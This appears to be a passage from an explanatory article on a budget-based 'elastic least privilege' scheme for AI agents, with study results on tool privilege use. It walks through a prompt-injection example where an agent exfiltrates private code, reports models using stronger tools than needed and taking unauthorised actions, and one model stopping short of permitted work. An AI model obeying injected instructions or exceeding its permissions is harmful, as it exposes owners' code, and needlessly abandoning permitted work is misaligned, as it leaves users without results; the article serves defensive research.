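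Borrowed permissions expire, and while the agent holds them, they draw on a budget that slowly refills. Software outside the agent issues the credentials and withdraws every borrowed permission if the budget runs out. The agent can see what each permission would cost and can return one early to save money. The cost per minute is

*s* × (the sum of *w* × *h* over all borrowed permissions).

The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. With one of three elements present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The third element would make *s* infinite, so the software refuses it.

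Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read strangers' problem reports, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element, which raises the rate for reading and writing together to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for 6 minutes, then borrows write access for 6 more and returns both, it uses 93 units, including a small extra charge for the second request. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The first plan also lets the agent change code for only 6 minutes instead of 20.

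The proposal also includes a worked example of an attack. An agent follows a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it, borrowing read access to one more private repository each minute. After eight repositories, it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The owner then receives a single question covering the ninth request and the 21 that follow. Ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

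In this example, the ceiling protects the code. The agent holds each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes, long enough to copy a great deal, but the software blocks it from publishing anything in the same session. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can reach and for how long. The example is a short simulation with numbers chosen for illustration, so it shows how the rules work but not whether they would work well.

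### Does a visible price change the agent's choice?

An agent has no natural reason to save its budget, so prices may not affect its choices. In their rerun of the 544 tasks, Parkinson and colleagues tested visible prices without an enforced budget. They labeled each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. As a placebo, they used labels of the same form in other runs to show each tool's typical response time. They also tested the least-privilege instruction with and without the price labels.

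The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed without using a stronger tool. It omits Llama 3.1 8B, which often called tools that didn't exist.

| Model | Neither | Price labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
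| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Price labels alone did little to stop most models from using stronger tools, although they cut early use by 50 to 69 percent on DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.2. Most of those agents tried the remaining ordinary tools first and then used a stronger one. On a task to publish an article, for example, Qwen3.5 normally turned to a stronger tool after one error. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using a stronger one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

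The placebo didn't reduce early use on any model, and it raised DeepSeek's from 18.6 to 30.7 percent. So the content of the labels mattered, unlike the content of the budget sentence Nabi and colleagues tested on coding agents. But the instruction told agents to retry, which always worked in this test, so it might help less where an ordinary tool stays broken.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. It avoided excessive privilege but under-used the access it was free to use, since one more call would have finished the job. The instruction raised the share of tasks it completed by any means from 20 to 32 percent.

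### The burden of approvals

Nobody has yet tested visible prices together with an enforced budget. The usual alternative is to start the agent with a narrow list of permissions and have a person approve every addition. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves that many could easily approve a bad one out of habit. A single request for access to 22 private repositories, made while the agent was summarising problem reports, would be much easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate requests.

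Pausing for a person seems to prevent some over-use. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 percent in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. Across the models they compared, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 75 percent compared with 70 percent in Claude Code. The two products differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, so the pauses may not account for the whole gap. The study didn't measure how much of a person's time the pauses would take.

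Elastic permissions would replace some of that work with setting the prices and the budget and labeling every tool correctly. A tool wrongly marked as unable to publish would let the agent bypass the ceiling. The ceiling would also block some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public repository after reading a stranger's problem report, unless the owner approved an exception. An attacker could stop the agent from working by using up its budget.

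The system would probably save the most effort on reading and small, reversible changes, where the agent could borrow the access it needs without interrupting anyone. A budget measured in minutes gives little protection against actions that take seconds and can't be undone. The proposal keeps the older controls for those actions, so the owner either forbids them or approves each use.
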